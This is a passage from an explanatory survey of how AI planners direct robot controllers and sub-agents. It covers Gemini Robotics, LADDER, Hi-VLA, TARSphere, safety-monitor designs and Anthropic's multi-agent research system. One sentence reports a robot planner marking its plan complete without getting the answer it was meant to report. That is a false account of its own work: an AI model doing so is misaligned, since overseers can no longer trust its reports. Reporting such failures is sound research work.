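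*Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to sort objects into compost, recycling and trash according to local rules. The planner searches the web for the rules, looks at the objects and works out where each one belongs. It then writes an instruction for a single step, perhaps "put the apple core in the compost bin".

Before moving, the VLA writes a short note that becomes part of its own input. The example notes in the team's technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), name the next step and describe the motion, as in "left arm moves forward". Before reaching for the apple core, the VLA might write that it should pick up the core with its left hand. When the planner judges from the camera images that the core has reached the bin, it moves on to the next object.

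The notes also help the VLA recover from mistakes. In one run, a humanoid was packing a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The VLA's next note was to pick up the bottle with the left hand. Gat's rule is that controllers should detect their own failures, and this comes closer to it than Helix's progress estimate does, although the VLA dealt with the slip itself instead of reporting it.

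Robots made more progress on multi-step tasks with the notes than without them. The team thinks this is because going straight from "sort the clothes" to arm movements is hard, and putting the steps into words first splits the problem into two easier ones. The team also argues that the notes let people predict what the robot will do, but comparing robots with and without notes can't confirm this, because it doesn't involve changing individual notes the way Xie and colleagues changed waypoints.

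A readable order can still be wrong. Suppose the planner finds the recycling rules for a neighbouring town and orders the robot to put the core in the trash. The VLA carries out the order, and the planner's check passes because the core is in the bin specified in the order. Only someone who looked at the search result would find the mistake.

### Two planners with the same controller

The team tested version 1.5 on eight long tasks, using two types of two-armed robot. Three tasks, including trash sorting, required a web search. Two required the robot to memorise a scene and restore it later, and one, putting blocks in a drawer, had nine steps. The team ran the VLA without a planner, with ER 1.5 as its planner, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, as its planner.

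On its own, the VLA scored at most 44% for progress, a measure that gives credit for partly finished tasks. With ER 1.5, it often scored close to 80%. On the more complex tasks, its score with ER 1.5 was nearly double its score with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team also sorted the failed subtasks by cause.

| Kind of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: a wrong plan or a wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
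| Success detection: ending a subtask too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action: the VLA doesn't complete the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Fewer planning failures account for 16.5 of the 22.5 points separating the two totals, so the choice of planner mattered a great deal. But a 22% failure rate is still high for a single subtask. If failures were independent and the robot never retried, it would finish a nine-step task only about 11% of the time (0.78^9). The real agent can retry, so it should do better.

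The main text of the report defines the three kinds of failure but doesn't explain who assigned the labels or how they settled doubtful cases. This matters because both systems used the same VLA, yet its own failures fell from 13% to 9%. The drop could be due to chance, which is hard to rule out because the table doesn't give the number of trials, or ER 1.5 may have written instructions that were easier to follow. If a planner writes "clear away the leftovers" and the arm picks up a full plate, one person might blame the vague instruction and another the arm. The "action" row therefore partly measures the planner. A later DeepMind study by Hu and colleagues examined such hierarchies with tighter controls.

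### What changed in version 2

Google released Gemini Robotics 2, with a new planner called ER 2, on 30 July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner that processes continuous video and plans the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one. This is meant to remove the pauses earlier robots needed for planning. ER 2 also works with controllers from other companies. A developer can declare any VLA or navigation program as a tool, and in one demonstration ER 2 directed Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack.

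Earlier versions of the VLA controlled only a humanoid's upper body, while the new one also controls walking and crouching. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) gives the example of the order "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, steps over to the shelves and puts it in place. One sentence now covers what could have been four subtasks. This leaves the planner with less to do, but if the robot drops the can, the planner's orders give fewer clues about which step failed.

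ER 2 can also coordinate several robots on one job. Google's demonstration pairs Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, with the two-armed Franka F3 Duo. The announcements give no success rate for this. Coordination presumably makes success detection more important, because one robot's mistake about whether a step is finished can disrupt another robot's work.

Google published two results on how well ER 2 judges progress. It sorted video frames into five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%, and was right 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. In a test of finding when something happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, its accuracy was 91.3% and its average error was 0.96 seconds. If coffee were pouring at 50 millilitres per second, stopping that late would add nearly 50 millilitres to the cup.

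Hansen and Xu also found that ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, whether paired with a real VLA, a simulated one or a person operating the robot remotely. A person rarely fails to carry out a clear instruction, so most of the remaining failures with the human operator should be due to the planner. Unlike the 1.5 report, neither announcement breaks failures down by cause.

### ASIMOV-Agentic: is the planner a safe orchestrator?

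ASIMOV is Google DeepMind's series of safety tests for robot models. The 2025 edition, ASIMOV-2.0, consists mostly of questions about text, images and videos. In one example, the instructions limit each arm to 10 kg, require both arms for heavier objects and rule out anything over 20 kg. The model has to point to the objects it may lift. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, every leading model in that year's tests violated such constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to combine them with physics and visual input.

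Google introduced ASIMOV-Agentic with version 2 to test how a planner behaves when it is in charge of a VLA. The test covers four abilities, illustrated here with invented cases from the waste-sorting job:

- refusing unsafe tool calls, such as pressing down the rubbish while somebody's hand is in the bin;
- judging whether a task is possible, for example whether a full bag is too heavy for the arm;
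- watching the scene for new dangers, such as a child reaching for broken glass;
- asking a person when unsure, for example about what an unlabelled bottle contains.

SayCan had a separate estimate of whether each skill would work. ER 2 has to make that judgement itself, so it makes sense to test how well it does so. Google's announcements and model card give no ASIMOV-Agentic scores and refer readers to a separate safety report. Google does report that ER 2 outperformed ER 1.6 on following safety instructions and on detecting people nearby. Interpreting any ASIMOV-Agentic score would also require knowing the share of tasks completed, because a planner could avoid every unsafe call by refusing every task.

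*ARC* argues that even a good result wouldn't be enough, because the test covers a model's behaviour and doesn't certify a whole robot or determine what the robot may do at a particular site.

### Which part should stop the robot?

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. It does this by calling a safety tool. The main argument for giving a planner this job is that danger often depends on what is happening as well as on distance. A sensor can detect a hand 30 cm away, but not that the robot is holding boiling water or that the hand belongs to a toddler.

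The main argument against this approach is delay. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight VLMs guide a robot through a simulated city, choosing one short move, turn or wait at a time. They ran the hardest setting with the simulation paused while the model reasoned, and again with the city still moving. They also repeated the moving version with the models set to reason more than they do by default.

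| Average over eight models | City paused | City moving | City moving, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Reached it without any safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Collisions per run while thinking | 0 | 34.3 | 56.1 |
| Collisions per run while acting | 3.3 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

Collisions rose twelvefold when the city kept moving, but most of them happened while the robot was waiting for the model's output. The robot had no move under way, so these were mostly people and objects running into it, and an emergency stop wouldn't have helped. The twelvefold figure therefore overstates the case against a planner that only has to stop the robot. The collisions during the robot's own actions are better evidence. They nearly doubled, which is consistent with the models acting on old images, although the instructions for the two versions also differed.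 More reasoning reduced these collisions only slightly. The study didn't include ER 2 or test a fast safety module alongside the planner.

Anthropic's Fable, one of the models, took 5.8 seconds to respond at medium reasoning effort and 51.9 seconds at higher effort. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 8 metres in 5.8 seconds. ER 2 is faster, but an error of 0.96 seconds still corresponds to 1.3 metres of walking. A module that checks 50 times a second would check again before the person had moved 3 cm.

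*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a small event monitor that runs alongside the planner. It uses fixed rules, a small VLM or both to detect events such as a person entering the workspace. It can then slow or stop the robot without waiting for the planner, and it interrupts the planner if the event affects the task. This is a design proposal, and the main argument for it is that planners are slow.

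Planners' judgement isn't reliable enough to be the only safeguard either. *LEASH* (2026) reports harm rates from 9% to 77% for six models on a robot safety test. It proposes a separate safety layer with three gates that can be added to almost any robot agent. But the planner and the gates share one safety policy, so a danger missing from that policy might get past all of them.

The 1.5 report describes separate low-level systems on the robot, for example for avoiding collisions, so Google doesn't rely on the planner alone for safety. Before ER 2 was released, Google DeepMind's safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, described stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including those in healthcare, transportation and any other area where safety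 protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

On this evidence, a fast module should be able to stop the robot by itself. The planner is better suited to less urgent decisions, such as setting a wider safety distance before the robot picks up boiling water, or deciding when it is safe to continue. The fast module still has to notify the planner of a stop, or the planner's next order could restart the arm. A humanoid that stops in mid-step also has to keep its balance, so stopping it can't simply mean cutting the power.

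### TARSphere: why 2,535 runs failed

Collisions were also common in *TARSphere* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026), which tested eight models as planners for a simulated humanoid in homes and commercial buildings. All eight used the same set of robot skills. The robot had to find something out and report it to a person, or fetch an object and deliver it. In some versions the request changed partway through, or the robot needed help from someone else.

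Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, completing 40.6% of the reporting tasks and 47.8% of the deliveries. It collided with something in 84% of the reporting runs and 98% of the deliveries, but ordinary contact didn't count as failure. The two models built specifically for robots completed none of the tasks, whereas in the 1.5 report a specialised planner clearly beat a general one. However, these two were openly available models from other developers, and the test didn't include ER 2.

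The team then assigned one main cause to each of 2,535 failed runs, using a model to help analyse the recorded movements and camera images. For Qwen3.7-Plus, 52.9% of failures were tool-interface errors, or errors in how the planner used the robot's skills. For Qwen3.8-27B and Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, the most common cause was losing track of the state of the task, at 48.9% and 46.1% of failures. In one run, Hy-Embodied marked its plan as complete without obtaining the answer it was supposed to report.

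The team recorded the cause of each failure separately from the stage at which the run failed. This is useful because a robot may fail at the handover because of a mistake it made much earlier. But the cause labels are less certain than the precise percentages suggest. The team gave each run only one main cause, even if several things went wrong, and it checked the scoring of plans and reports against human judges but did not check these labels that way.

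In a separate, more direct test of the cause, the team gave Gemini 3.8 Flash artificial help with moving, holding objects, locating them and mapping the building. Its success rate on 30 delivery tasks rose only from 60% to 66.7%. When the request changed partway through, the same help raised it from 46.7% to 53.3%. The gap between the two kinds of task stayed the same, so better execution didn't make the planner any better at coping with a new request.

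## Hi-VLA and LADDER: two experiments on what makes robot orchestration work

The TARSphere results suggest that robots need better planning more than better movement. Two 2026 studies of robot arms examined the question more systematically, and their results seem to conflict. In June, Hu and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the same controller can do far better or worse depending on how the planner works with it. *LADDER*, from October, found that a robot arm fails most long tasks even when its orchestrator has the right subgoals and perfect checks.

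### Hi-VLA: changing one part at a time

Hu and colleagues use the name Hi-VLA (hierarchical vision-language-action) for any system in which a VLM planner directs a VLA in words. They tested such systems on ALOHA, a two-armed tabletop robot, mostly in simulation. Five of the 15 simulated tasks were short, such as putting a banana in a bowl. Five were long compared with the controller's training recordings, though they took only two or three placements. The other five needed some interpretation, such as "put the sourest fruit in the bowl". Each design had 200 trials per task, with two minutes per trial.

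| Design | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% |
| Naive hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% |
| Controller alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% |

All three designs used the same controller. The naive hierarchy called a planner at fixed intervals and gave it only the raw camera images, with no memory and no reasoning before it answered. Compared with the controller alone, this design scored 15 points higher on long tasks and no higher on short ones. The best hierarchy added another 26 points on long tasks. A second experiment with a different planner, controller and simulator ranked the designs in the same order, with 83.8% for the best hierarchy, 70.0% for the naive one and 43.3% for the controller alone.

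The best version on the simulated ALOHA used data from the simulator about which objects were touching, which a real robot lacks, to describe the scene and judge whether a subgoal was complete. For the real ALOHA, the team instead used boxes drawn around objects in the camera image. The robot had to put fruit on plates of matching colours, and over five trials it placed 12 of 15 fruits correctly, compared with nine for the naive hierarchy and three for the controller alone. This is good evidence that a planner helps, but the three-fruit difference between the two hierarchies could be chance.

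### What made the planner more useful

Hu and colleagues changed a standard set-up one component at a time to find out which choices mattered. Its planner was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reasoned before answering and took over every eight seconds. The planner received a text description of the scene, including the contact information, and a record of the last three steps.

| Change to the standard set-up | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
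|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| No reasoning before answering | 47.0% | 71.8% |
| Smaller planner, Flash-Lite | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| Larger planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.1% | 74.4% |
| Planner predicts how long each step will take | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| Success detector as the trigger | 57.4% | 80.9% |
| Camera image only, no description | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Object boxes instead of contact information | 47.9% | 68.5% |
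| Lessons from earlier episodes | 60.0% | 80.3% |

Reasoning mattered more than the planner's size. It raised Flash-Lite's success on long tasks from 48.7% to 58.2%, above the larger Pro model's result. Hu and colleagues suggest that moving fruit and cups takes little specialised knowledge, and that a larger model might help more with something like an unfamiliar coffee machine. In the second experiment, success did not rise steadily with size, as planners with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 76.0%, 70.7% and 73.3%. But a planner can be too small to track subgoals reliably. In *LADDER*'s tests on still images, a model with 2 billion parameters tracked every subgoal correctly in only 9.3% of images, compared with 47.9% for the 8-billion version from the same family.

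The success detector was the best trigger overall, because it returned control when the subgoal was complete. Asking the planner to predict a step's duration worked worst, probably because the controller takes a different amount of time on each attempt. For a simple timer, Hu and colleagues recommend four to eight seconds. Longer intervals can use up the time available for a multi-step task, and shorter ones require more planner calls for little benefit.

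The team then deliberately made the detector less accurate. Making it wrong 10% of the time did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of success did much more damage than missed successes, since they made the planner move on too early. The test probably understates the harm from missed successes, because the added errors were random and the next check would often correct them. A real detector that can't see into a bowl may make the same mistake every time.

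The planner also had trouble with the camera images. Adding an ordinary text description didn't help, but adding the positions of objects did, and information about physical contact helped more. This suggests that part of the planner's difficulty was working out where things were.

Memory of the current episode made almost no difference, whether the planner received only the last step or the whole record. Lessons from other episodes helped more. The team ran each task ten times and had a VLM summarise what the controller could and couldn't do, much as LITEN's planner learned from its failed attempts. The planner could then choose instructions that suited the controller.

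Some of these gains are uncertain because the paper gives two results for the standard set-up on long tasks, 52.4% in most tables and 58.2% in the comparison of memory lengths. If the higher figure is correct, the success detector and the lessons barely changed performance on long tasks. Their gains on reasoning tasks, about eight points each, don't depend on that figure.

### When the controller stops following instructions

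Hu and colleagues tried to improve the controller, a small VLA with one billion parameters trained on real robots, by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from the simulator they used for the tests. Success fell from 63.4% to 54.6% on short tasks and from 41.3% to 7.5% on long ones. This was the most surprising result, because practice in the test environment would normally be expected to help.

The drop on short tasks explains only part of the drop on long ones. If each placement succeeded 54.6% of the time, independently of the others, the controller should still have completed about 27% of the long tasks. Hu and colleagues think the controller had lost steerability. A planner writes a new sentence for each instruction, so a controller that responds only to familiar wording will fail even when the instruction is right.

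A more direct test used a version of the VLA π0.5 fine-tuned on a single instruction. The robot had to put two objects in a basket from descriptions such as "the condiment you would put on a hot dog", which the planner translated into plain commands. With the same planner, success fell from 73.3% to 32.0% after fine-tuning.

*Breaking Lock-In* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem *lock-in*. It arises when developers fine-tune a controller on a small set of demonstrations, about 80 to 100 per task in the paper's experiments. A controller trained to put a green mug on a plate may keep picking up the green mug when told to move the red one. If every demonstration used the right-hand cup, it may ignore an instruction to take the left one. Many tests reuse the training instructions, so developers may see the controller improve at its trained task without noticing that it has become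 much less useful to a planner.

Huang and colleagues' remedy, DeLock, has two parts. During fine-tuning, it penalises changes to the part of the network that processes images. When the robot runs, it computes each adjustment to the movement twice, once with the new instruction and once with the instruction from training, and combines them:

v = v_old + w(v_new − v_old)

Here v_old is the adjustment under the training instruction, v_new is the adjustment under the new instruction, and w sets how strongly to favour the new one. With w = 1, the result is v_new. A larger w exaggerates the difference and pushes the arm further from its practised movement. Suppose the new instruction is to go left, but v_old moves the gripper 4 cm to the right and v_new moves it 3 cm to the right. With w = 5, the result is 4 + 5 × (3 − 4) = −1, so the gripper moves 1 cm to the left.

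With both parts, the robot followed the instruction to take the left cup in 14 of 20 trials. Without the second part, it never did. For the mug of a different colour, protecting the image processing alone led to 17 successes out of 20, compared with 19 for the full method. DeLock's drawbacks are that it requires the training instruction and has to run the controller twice.

Even without new fine-tuning by the user, controllers differ widely in how well they cope with rewording. LIBERO-Para, a test that rewords instructions without changing the task, lowered the success rates of seven VLAs by 22 to 52 points, according to *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026). On the same test, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) measured success rates from 51% to 82% across open models. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) added neutral adverbs such as "perhaps" to the end of an instruction,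 which should make no difference. Two extra words lowered one small model's success rate by 31.8 points and that of a variant by 76.0. In a similar test with randomly chosen words, the success rates of six other models changed by at most 4.5 points.

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* that a planner's reasoning is wasted if the controller can't follow the resulting order, so they train the controller on many kinds of order. They used other models to relabel existing robot recordings, turning about 38,000 task descriptions into nearly two million commands. These include whole tasks, small movements such as "move left", and points in the camera image. If the controller can't follow an order containing the word "whisk", the planner can tell it to grasp the object at a particular point. On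 a real robot arm, their system worked better than earlier systems that used only one kind of order.

### LADDER: from one subgoal to ten

*LADDER* has 145 simulated tasks that need between one and ten placements. Nearly all belong to a series in which each task adds subgoals to a shorter one in the same scene. The researchers ran ten systems for 2,024 episodes each, using two kinds of robot arm. The simulation paused while a system was computing, so slow planners were not penalized.

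The controllers completed a single subgoal 85.4% of the time. If a robot completes each subgoal independently with probability p, its chance of completing n subgoals is pⁿ. The controller alone should then complete two subgoals 73% of the time (0.854²) and five 45% of the time (0.854⁵). The table compares such predictions with the results for three systems. The second used the gripper rule as its trigger and a VLM to check the camera image. The third received the true subgoals and perfect checks from the simulator.

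| System | One subgoal | Two: predicted | Two: actual | Five: predicted | Five: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 85.4% | 73% | 26.9% | 45% | 0% |
| Planner with camera checks | 80.2% | 64% | 58.4% | 33% | 8.3% |
| True subgoals, perfect checks | 80.2% | 64% | 64.7% | 33% | 11.1% |

For the controller alone, the prediction already fails at two subgoals, because a longer instruction is a different kind of task. The controller learned mostly from recordings of single placements, and it has no separate part that tracks which objects it has already moved. In the Franka arm tests, it completed all 16 single-subgoal episodes, so the formula predicts 100% at any length, but it completed only 46.9% of the episodes with two subgoals and none of the 24 with five.

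A planner largely solves this by giving the controller one short instruction at a time. With perfect checks, the success rate for two subgoals was almost exactly what the formula predicts, but for five subgoals it was only a third of the predicted rate.

One reason is that each new subgoal starts where the last one ended, so the arm may be in a position from which the controller never practised the next movement. *ReSteer* (2026) describes a robot that is moving to close an oven and ignores a new order to put a bowl in the sink, although it can do both tasks separately. The robot can also knock away an object it has already placed, or spend so long on one object that it has no time for the rest.

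Differences in difficulty between scenes should have had the opposite effect. Suppose a robot completes every subgoal in half the scenes and 60% of subgoals in the other half. Its average subgoal success rate is 80%, but it would finish five subgoals in 54% of episodes, well above the 33% that 0.8⁵ predicts. The shortfall in *LADDER* is therefore probably not just a result of averaging over easy and hard scenes. However, the mix of scenes and task types also changes with task length, which complicates the comparison. For example, many of the longest tasks require the robot to return objects to places they were moved from earlier.

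### Where the subgoals were lost

Systems without verification often moved on too soon. The robot lost 43.4% of all subgoals this way with a timer as the trigger, and 32.6% with the gripper rule. Adding a camera check to the gripper rule reduced the loss to 3.4%.

That is a large improvement in orchestration, but the share of tasks completed rose only from 21.7% to 25.0%. The robot no longer skipped the carrot it had failed to pick up, but it often kept trying until time ran out. A check can detect a failed grasp, but repeating the same order doesn't necessarily lead to a better grasp. Averaged over the three sets of tests, the robot never started about 22% of subgoals because it was still working on earlier ones. It completed another 6% and later undid them.

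The checker also made mistakes. Over 23,145 calls, its reports of success were right 88.6% of the time, but it recognised only 61.8% of completed subgoals. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that missing a success is less harmful than wrongly reporting one. But when the checker misses a success, the robot keeps working on a subgoal it has already completed.

Perfect checks and true subgoals raised overall success to 29.6%, only 4.5 percentage points higher than the planner achieved with camera checks. *LADDER* therefore concludes that the controller's physical execution is the main limit on success.

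"Physical execution" covers more than clumsy movement, however. On the Franka arm, no system lost more than 2.3% of subgoals because the gripper missed an object. The controller working alone lost 15.4% by putting objects in the wrong container, and shorter instructions from the planner, combined with camera checks, reduced this to 4.8%. Under a planner, the controller also sometimes picked up objects it had already placed correctly. Many of these losses look like failures to follow instructions, the same weakness Hu and colleagues found after fine-tuning.

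The results on real robots followed the same pattern. On tasks with several subgoals, adding a planner with camera checks raised success from 1.2% to 31.0% on one arm and from 5.6% to 58.3% on the other.

### GPT-Policy: a planner that moves the arm directly

GPT-Policy avoids the problem of steerability by having no learned controller. In *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a small set of motion tools, so the model sends waypoints instead of sentences that a controller has to interpret. In one call, the model specifies the gripper's position and orientation, and in another it opens or closes the gripper. Ordinary software calculates the joint angles, rejects targets the arm can't reach closely enough, and moves the arm. The model then receives new images and the arm's measured position before choosing the next call.

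In *LADDER*, GPT-Policy completed 62.0% of episodes, more than twice as many as the learned controller with true subgoals and perfect checks. The comparison favours GPT-Policy because it used exact depth images from the simulator, which the learned controllers didn't use, and a different planner. The other simulated systems that used a hosted model ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

PSP-Agent, which *LADDER*'s own researchers built, helps separate these effects because it also calls motion tools but uses Gemini 3.7 Flash. It completed 40.1% of episodes, so the stronger planner can't fully explain why tool calls did better. Exact depth may not fully explain it either, because PSP-Agent had to estimate depth from camera images on the real arms and still completed 76.2% and 75.0% of tasks with several subgoals. The team ran PSP-Agent a month after the other systems and gave it more time on one task.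 *LADDER* didn't test GPT-Policy on real robots.

Systems with motion tools can still perform poorly. CaP-X, which writes a program and checks the scene only after running it, completed 25.0% of episodes. TiPToP, which plans all its movements from the first view, completed 9.4%, and it couldn't find a plan for about half of its subgoals. GPT-Policy and PSP-Agent get feedback after each tool call, which probably helps them recover from errors.

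GPT-Policy is also expensive and slow. Its model calls cost up to $4.02 per episode in *LADDER*, compared with $0.13 for PSP-Agent and less than five cents for the planner with camera checks. The last figure excludes the cost of running the learned controller. In Cheng and colleagues' own trials on real robots, putting a lemon on a plate took about eight minutes and 35 decisions. GPT-Policy failed all three attempts to pick up a towel, averaging almost 25 minutes per attempt. When given a video of a person doing the task, it succeeded in two of three attempts, with an average time of 19 minutes.

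Collisions between the robot's two arms were a recurring problem. Cheng and colleagues call for a separate safety layer that can interrupt unsafe movements without waiting for the VLM. They also suggest adding a fast controller, such as a VLA, for fine positioning and coordinating the arms. GPT-Policy's success in a paused simulation therefore doesn't show that robots can do without fast controllers.

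### Is the bottleneck the orchestration or the controller?

Hu and colleagues' strongest evidence that orchestration matters comes from tests with a scripted controller that carried out short orders almost perfectly. With the full hierarchy, the system completed about 95% of a set of difficult long tasks. Removing parts of the orchestration could reduce this to nearly zero. The test may exaggerate the effect, because the scripted controller did nothing unless software could find a known verb and noun in the order. A learned controller might have carried out some of the orders that the scripted one rejected.

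This result is consistent with *LADDER*, because a robot needs both the right order and a controller that can carry it out. Making one part perfect leaves the failures of the other. The two papers also report similar results for tasks of similar length. Hu and colleagues' best hierarchy completed 67% of tasks with two or three placements, and *LADDER*'s system with perfect checks completed 65% of tasks with two. The comparison is rough because the robots and scenes were different, but much of *LADDER*'s low overall score comes from longer tasks.

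*LADDER*'s 29.6% also isn't an upper limit on what better orchestration could achieve with the same controller. The system had perfect checks on whether each subgoal had succeeded, but after a failure it could only repeat the same order, immediately or later. It couldn't reword the order, learn which orders the controller handled well, or use a different tool.

VoLo, an orchestrator from NVIDIA and the University of Michigan, has more options. It checks the scene about every five seconds and can interrupt the controller, rewrite its order, or use separate tools for grasping and placing. *LADDER* tested VoLo with only the learned controller, and it did about as well as the planner with camera checks. *VoLo* (Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026) tested the full system on its own set of 126 tasks, most much shorter than *LADDER*'s longest.

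| Kind of task | Controller alone | Planner with tools | Planner with controller | Planner with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 11.1% | 32.2% | 44.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | 13.1% | 13.1% | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| Complex references | 16.7% | 9.4% | 40.6% | 51.0% |
| World knowledge | 9.4% | 16.7% | 20.8% | 25.0% |

Here the planner did better with a learned controller than with tools, whereas the best tool-calling systems performed best in *LADDER*. The better choice evidently depends on the tools, the planner and the tasks. Giving the planner both produced the highest score in every group, though the overall advantage over a planner with only the controller was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

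The combination can help because the two ways of moving fail differently. If the grasping tool misses a cup, it may still leave the gripper close enough for the learned controller to pick up the cup. The improvement comes from giving the planner another way to act when the first one fails, so it is hard to separate better orchestration from better execution.

The results suggest starting with verification, because it adds little overhead and prevents most skipped subgoals. If the robot still gets stuck repeating an order, the developer can then test whether the controller follows that order in the planner's wording. A controller that understands the order but can't grasp the object needs more training or another tool. One that reaches for the wrong object may need broader training, since more practice on a single instruction could make it worse.

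## Anthropic's research system: a lead agent and its sub-agents

Anthropic's research system is part of Claude, the company's AI assistant, and handles questions that need a lot of searching. Its planner directs other language models, which can follow instructions in almost any wording, so steerability is less of a problem than with a robot arm. Misunderstandings still happen because each sub-agent starts with an empty context and has only the planner's written instructions to work from. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the company's engineering post from June 2025, describes how the system works and what went wrong in early versions.

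### From a question to a cited report

Suppose somebody asks for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A lead agent, acting as planner and orchestrator, writes a plan and saves it outside its context. Otherwise the plan could be lost, because the software cuts the context short once it passes 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

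The lead agent then creates sub-agents, typically three to five at a time, and gives each a part of the job, here perhaps a batch of companies. Each sub-agent searches in its own context, evaluates the results and adjusts its next query. It returns only its findings, so the lead agent doesn't have to read every page the sub-agents read. The lead agent combines the findings and either orders more research or stops. A separate citation agent then checks the report against the documents to match each claim to its source.

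The lead agent resumes only when every sub-agent in a batch has finished. This rule is simple, but one slow search can hold up the whole system. The lead agent also can't redirect a sub-agent that is going in the wrong direction, and sub-agents can't warn each other. Anthropic expected to let sub-agents run more independently later, which would make errors harder to contain.

The citation step can't improve a poor source. Early versions of the system preferred pages written to rank high in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs. Human testers noticed this preference, which the automated tests had missed, and Anthropic added advice on judging sources to the prompts.

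### What a sub-agent needs to be told

At first the lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each instruction needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

A better order, to give an invented example, might request a table of the carmakers that cut production in 2021 for lack of chips, with a source for each row. It would tell the sub-agent to use company reports before news articles and to leave out 2025, because another agent is covering that year. The sub-agent has no other source of information about the other agents' work.

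In other early failures, the lead agent created 50 sub-agents for a simple question, or agents kept searching for a source that didn't exist. The developers put limits in the prompt: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten sub-agents only for complex research.

Findings can also lose detail when the lead agent restates them. For long outputs such as code or data, Anthropic recommends that the sub-agent save its work to a file and give the lead agent only a reference to that file.

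### The agent that rewrites tool descriptions

Agents choose tools by reading their descriptions, and a bad description can send an agent to the wrong place. Anthropic therefore built an agent that tests a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrites its description so that later agents avoid the same mistakes. Agents using the new description finished their tasks 40% faster.

This agent and the tool descriptions it writes are the system's learning module. They work much like Voyager's skill library and carry a similar risk, since a wrong description would mislead every agent that used the tool. Shang and colleagues' results with written skills suggest testing each new description before other agents use it. The 40% gain is in speed and doesn't establish that the answers got better.

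### A large gain on an internal test

On Anthropic's own research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic published neither score, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. Outsiders also can't check the questions or the grading.

The team also used far more text. Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, nearly four times the figure for a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic gives the extra tokens as the main reason multi-agent systems work. A single agent can't simply use four times as many tokens, because its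 context fills up, but the comparison still doesn't separate the benefit of dividing the work from the benefit of doing more of it.

### Cognition's objection

The day before Anthropic's post appeared, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published the opposite advice. In *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines an agent that has to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The agent assigns the background to one sub-agent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands its task and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

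Sending both sub-agents the original request doesn't fully solve this, because the meaning of a subtask may depend on earlier conversation and on what the planner found while dividing up the job. Yan's first principle is to share the full trace. Even then, two sub-agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background may come out in different styles. Yan's second principle is that every action carries unstated decisions, which can conflict. Yan recommends a single agent that does everything in sequence, with a second model to compress the history if it gets too long.

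The game is a made-up example, and Yan doesn't report an experiment. Coding tools provide a more persuasive example from practice. In 2024, many of them had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model apply it to the file. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous, much as a robot's controller can misinterpret its planner's instructions. By 2025, most tools had one model decide on the edit and make it.

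LangChain, which makes software for building agents, replied that both posts are largely about the same problem, how to get the right context to each agent. The posts disagree less than their titles suggest. Anthropic warned in its post that sub-agents are a poor fit for most coding tasks and for any work where all the agents need the same context. Yan did not object to the sub-agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. At that time, those sub-agents answered questions and usually wrote no code.

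The difference between reading and writing explains much of this. If two sub-agents return conflicting figures on the chip shortage, the lead agent can compare their sources. Conflicts are harder to resolve when each sub-agent writes half of a program, because the halves have to run together and somebody may have to rewrite one of them.

### Where both companies ended up

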